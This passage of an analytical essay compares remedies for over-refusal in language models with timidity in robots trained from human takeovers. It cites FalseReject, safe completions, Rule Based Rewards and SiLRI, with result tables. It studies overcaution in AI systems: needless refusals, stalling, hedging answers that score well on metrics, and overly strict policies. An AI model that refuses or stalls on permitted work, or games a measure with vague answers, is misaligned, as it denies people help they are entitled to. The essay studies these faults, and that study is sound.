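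The robot version would reward the lander for touching down and cap its takeover rate. If the supervisor stops 10% of good landings, a cap of 10% lets the craft try to land every time, a cap of 5% lets it try half the time, and a cap of 1% lets it try one time in ten. The cap limits how many false alarms the robot may cause but doesn't identify which takeovers are false alarms. Dai and colleagues describe their work as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents acting under such limits, with training on human ratings. Their work therefore already applies the mathematics of safe reinforcement learning to language models, though their experiments covered only single-turn conversations and involved no takeovers.

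### Stay close to a capable prior policy

RIFT penalised departures from the lander's prior policy, which kept the lander landing. Language-model developers already use the same kind of penalty. In each setting, researchers need to test whether the prior policy can do the task without being timid.

*Q-OIL* stayed close to a prior policy by construction in its two-armed tasks. The prior was a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. The researchers first trained it on 25 demonstrations of each task, then froze it and trained a small second policy to adjust its movements:

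movement = prior's movement + η · correction.

A small η keeps the robot's behavior close to its prior. This preserves the robot's skills, but if the prior always stops short of the beaker, it also preserves that habit.

For language models, the best illustration comes from the baselines in *FalseReject*, an experiment on over-refusal by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who trained the same pretrained Llama 3 model on two sets of general examples. After training on a broad mixture of instructions, the model gave useful responses to 57% of harmless but alarming prompts and dealt safely with every harmful prompt in a standard test. After training on worked examples of reasoning, it responded usefully to 97% of the harmless prompts but dealt safely with only 17% of the harmful ones. Later training that kept the model close to the first version would preserve its over-refusal, while staying close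 to the second would preserve its willingness to help with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues did not start from ready-made assistants because the assistants' existing safety training would have confused the comparison.

Applying the lander's lesson to language models is an inference. A developer can check a robot's prior by timing the robot as it runs without a supervisor. To check a language model's prior, the developer needs borderline prompts with trustworthy labels, which are harder to get. The test set must also include harmful prompts that look innocent, because without them a prior toward answering everything would seem ideal.

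### Model the person's threshold

MILE predicts when a supervisor will take over from a robot, and a language model's reward model can give each rater a separate weight on harm. Both use a reaction as evidence about the person as well as the behaviour. The idea therefore applies in both settings, but a threshold fitted in one should not be reused in the other, because someone who is calm around robot arms may still be nervous about chemistry questions.

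The modelling is easier with text in one respect, because a developer can show the same response to 20 raters and compare their verdicts. Two people can't independently supervise the same live robot episode, because the first takeover changes what happens next. They could each mark where they would step in on a recording, or start from the same moment in a simulator. But marking a recording takes little effort and carries no risk, so their thresholds might differ from those in live supervision.

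The right threshold is easier to choose for robots than for language models. A developer can count the cups a robot breaks and work out what they cost, but the harm from a model's answer is hard to estimate because some users conceal their intent.

### Count excess caution as a fault

Training is unlikely to remove needless refusals or pointless waiting if it never penalizes them. To reduce needless refusals in language models, the FalseReject dataset provides about 16,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, in 44 categories. About 15,000 of them come with a response for training.

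To write the prompts, Zhang and colleagues extracted people, places, objects and ideas from known harmful requests. One language model combined them into a harmless prompt that sounded dangerous, and a second judged whether it was really unsafe. The researchers kept the prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it and a final check found it harmless. Human annotators also checked the test prompts. The training responses distinguish between safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answer the safe one in detail and explain the concern about the unsafe one.

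Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 general ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Harmful prompts handled safely (AdvBench) | Useful responses to hard OR-Bench prompts | Useful responses to FalseReject test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 100% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| General instructions and FalseReject | 100% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
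| Reasoning examples | 17.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Reasoning examples and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gain with general instructions was twice as large on FalseReject's own test as on OR-Bench, so part of it probably came from familiarity with the prompt style.

The scoring also makes this kind of training look better than it is. A partial answer that avoids harmful content counts as safe when the prompt is harmful and as useful when the prompt is harmless. A model that gave every user such an answer would score 100% in all three columns without ever answering a question fully. Training judged by this measure could replace over-refusal with permanent hedging, much as a lander might learn to descend only halfway.

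Training on prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful doesn't guarantee a large effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a model's internal activity to find harmless prompts that it represented much like harmful ones. Preference training on these prompts cut Llama 2's refusals on the hard OR-Bench set from 76.5% to 73.8%, compared with 75.1% for prompts picked at random from a larger pool. For Qwen2.5, refusals fell from 52.3% to 49.5% with the selected prompts. The selection helped both models, but they still refused about half the prompts or more. FalseReject achieved much larger gains with a different training method and models without built-in safety tuning, so the reason for the difference can't be determined from this comparison.

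A time penalty can partly counter timidity in robots. Zhao and colleagues gave their robot arms 10 points for finishing a task and deducted 0.05 for each step that didn't finish it. Ignoring discounting, 200 wasted steps cancel the reward for success. The penalty doesn't depend on how nervous a supervisor is, but it also pushes the robot to hurry when it should wait. Supervisors can add judgment by taking over when a robot stalls, as they did in *Q-OIL*.

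Penalizing delay would not discourage a language model from refusing, because a refusal takes almost no time. Rule Based Rewards instead penalized refusals of acceptable requests, but someone still had to decide which requests were acceptable. That decision is unreliable when a user conceals a harmful purpose, whereas a stalled robot arm is easy to see.

FalseReject's method for finding prompts might carry over to robots more easily than its data. Researchers could use a simulator to generate scenes that look dangerous, such as a gap that is narrow but wide enough to pass through, and keep those in which at least one trained robot stalls and a reference policy gets through safely. The simulator could record every collision, so the label "safe" wouldn't depend only on another model's classification. This is a proposal by analogy, and it would work only as well as the simulator matched the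 real world.

### Write the safety rule down

A written rule moves the decision about acceptable risk from the rater to whoever writes the rule. Rule Based Rewards turned OpenAI's policy into short statements that a grader could check. OpenAI's later work shows that such a policy can itself be too cautious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's earlier policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse any prompt that asked for "advice or instructions", or too closely resembled such a request. The revised policy depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so it allows a general overview of how thieves steal cars but still forbids detailed instructions.

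Changing a written policy is easier than retraining hundreds of raters, but someone has to notice that the policy needs changing. Yuan and colleagues had 3–5 outside reviewers judge each pair of responses without seeing the policy. Comparing such judgments with those of a grader that follows the policy could reveal topics on which the policy is unusually strict, as long as the reviewers aren't all cautious in the same way.

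Written rules are available as a remedy in both settings, because robot supervisors can follow them too. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every minor mistake made training less efficient and the robot too reliant on help, so they wrote a standard procedure for when to intervene. They used it to compare training methods fairly and did not report testing the same method with and without it, so its effect on timidity is an inference.

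Physical rules for robots are often easier to check than rules for language models, because a sensor can measure speed or distance while a grader has to interpret text. But a physical rule can leave out the task entirely, as the timid lander's descent-speed rule did. Writing the rule down removes one person's risk attitude from the training signal, but the robot still has to be rewarded for landing.

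### Loosen the pull of inconsistent corrections

People correct a robot more confidently in some situations than in others. When they hang a decorative Chinese knot on a hook, for example, they pick it up in much the same way each time, but their movements near the hook vary. Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, lets the robot depart further from the person's corrections where those corrections vary more.

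The method fits a model to the corrections that gives an average human action and a spread, σ(s), for each situation *s*. The robot's action should then satisfy

(squared distance from the average human action) ≤ 6 · σ(s) + 0.1.

A network learns a weight λ(s) for each situation, which grows when the robot exceeds this tolerance and shrinks when the robot stays within it. Training uses λ to balance copying the person against the critic's estimate of task value. Copying gets λ / (1 + λ) of the total weight, which is 80% when λ is 4 and 20% when λ is 0.25. Safe RLHF uses a similar adjustable weight to limit harm, whereas this one limits how far the robot's actions differ from the person's.

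In the knot task, SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after 60 minutes of training. HG-DAgger, which copies every correction, fell to 40% as it took in more poor corrections. When Zhao and colleagues replaced λ(s) with a constant of 0.5 in a bin-closing task, the robot learned quickly at first and then got worse. They also had a skilled and an unskilled operator each supervise a block-pushing task. SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% late in training, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied more between the operators. That difference is suggestive at best, because each operator supervised only one training run per method.

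SiLRI is designed to handle inconsistent supervisors, but a nervous supervisor can be very consistent. If someone always steers the gripper 20 cm clear of a glass, the method keeps the robot close to that habit because the supervisor's actions vary so little. It gives the robot more freedom when a supervisor's clearance varies between 5 and 20 cm, even though that supervisor is less cautious on average. This freedom is risky where failure is irreversible, because people may act inconsistently in the most dangerous situations.

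The closest counterpart for language models is to weight each comparison by how much the raters agree. A reward model already does some of this, because a narrow majority produces a smaller gap in scores than a wide one. A developer could go further by giving less weight to comparisons on which raters disagree, or by discarding them.

Discarding disputed comparisons, the language-model counterpart, presumably has the same weakness. If every annotator picks the refusal because the instructions asked which response was safer, agreement is high and the bias survives. Discarding disputed comparisons may also remove many of the borderline requests the model most needs to learn from. SiLRI can fall back on a visible result, such as a knot on a hook. A language model would need separate helpfulness ratings. Without them, its prior policy would determine its behavior.

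### Offer something between full action and stopping

Neither an emergency stop nor a bare refusal lets a system do only part of a task. Yuan and colleagues give an example of how badly this all-or-nothing choice can fit a request. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter question asking for the same information.

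Their alternative, safe completion, trains the model to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. One grader scores the response's safety *s* and another its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h · s.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full answer to the pyrotechnics question has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.3, a high-level answer has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and a bare refusal has *h* = 0 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and 0, so the high-level answer does best. Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. A model also gets no reward for being safe but useless, which is how the hovering lander avoided losing points.

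OpenAI used safe-completion training in GPT-5. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, a model trained this way was safer than one trained on refusals when the user's intent was unclear. It was also slightly more helpful on harmless and unclear prompts. On prompts classed as malicious, its helpfulness score was more than 1 point higher on a four-point scale. Human reviewers of a smaller set found it more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%, and rated the two models similarly for safety.

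The largest gain therefore came from better refusals of apparently malicious requests, which is separate from over-refusal. But the automatic classifier was cautious and labelled some arguably legitimate requests as malicious, so an unknown part of that gain may have come from harmless users getting more help.

A cautious safety grader would still make answers less useful, but the harm would be harder to notice. If it gave the command for ending a Python process a safety score of 0.5, the full answer would score 0.5 and a vague paragraph about managing processes could score 0.6. The programmer would then get the vague paragraph instead of the command, and a test that counts only refusals would record this as an improvement.

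Judging the response instead of the user's stated purpose makes concealed intent less of a problem, since withholding a dangerous detail works whatever the reason for asking. But this doesn't stop someone from collecting harmless-looking pieces of information over several conversations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative responses. Its own method changes only what a refusal contains, not the decision to refuse, so by design it improves refusals without making them less frequent.

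A robot's middle options might include moving more slowly, keeping more distance, asking for confirmation, or doing only the safe part of a job. RIFT's lander did something like this when its supervisor interrupted normal-speed descents: it descended slowly instead of hovering. A developer could deliberately reward such behaviour by multiplying a score for progress by a score for safety. This idea is extrapolated from the language-model results, which provide no evidence that it works for robots.

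Partial help is harder to carry over from language models to robots when a task takes a long sequence of actions. A partial answer is usually harmless, but a car that stops midway through a lane change is left across two lanes, and an arm that stops while handing over a hot pan may be worse than one that never picked it up. Before starting, a robot would have to choose how much of the task to do, or else be able to identify where in the task it can safely stop.

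### When a language model runs the robot

A robot could show both over-refusal and takeover-induced timidity if a language model interprets spoken commands and a controller trained from takeovers carries them out. If a user asks for a kitchen knife to chop onions, the language model might refuse because of the word "knife", or it might accept and the controller might then leave the arm hovering over the drawer. The user doesn't get the knife in either case, but the two failures need different repairs.

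An experiment could separate timidity from over-refusal by comparing four robots, one for each combination of a language model with or without safety training and a controller with or without takeover training. Researchers would give each robot harmless commands in alarming and neutral wordings, then record whether it accepted, whether it finished and how long it took. If the language model accepted 90% of commands and the controller completed 80% of those, the robot would do 72% of what people asked. Perfecting the controller alone could raise that only to 90%. *Q-OIL* tested a related combination by using takeovers to train corrections to a vision-language-action model, but it measured only completed tasks and human effort, on two jobs with no alarming commands.

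Remedies could also interfere with each other in such a robot. When a user takes over because a timid arm has stalled, training on that takeover teaches the arm to continue the task. But if the robot rightly refuses to mix two dangerous cleaning products and an impatient user takes over, the same training would treat the refusal as a stall. A user with a hidden motive could do this deliberately. The developer would need to record refusals and stalls as different events, and to prevent users from training the robot out of refusals that a written rule requires.

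The table lists where researchers have tried each remedy and the obstacles to transferring it. "Separately" means that different experiments tested the remedy on robots and on language models, so the comparison between the two is still an inference.

| Remedy | Where researchers have tried it | What it requires | Main obstacle to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate task value from caution | Both, separately | A task reward and an independent limit on harm | Helpfulness is harder to observe than a finished task, and the harm labels keep the rater's threshold |
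| Stay close to a prior policy | Both, separately | A prior that is capable and not timid | Checking a language model's prior takes well-labelled borderline prompts |
| Model the person's threshold | Robots; the rater version is an extension by inference | Several judgments of the same case and a measure of the stakes | Takeovers change what the next supervisor sees, and users' intentions are hidden |
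| Count excess caution as a fault | Both, separately | Examples of needless refusals or stalls | A stall is visible, but a needless refusal depends on the user's purpose |
| Write the safety rule down | Both, separately; effect on timidity not isolated | A rule that is not itself too strict | A rule about danger may say nothing about the task |
| Loosen the pull of inconsistent corrections | Robots | Repeated corrections and a task reward to fall back on | Consistent caution looks reliable, and disagreement may signal real danger |
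| Offer graded responses | Language models | Partial actions that are safe and useful | Stopping partway through a physical task can be dangerous |
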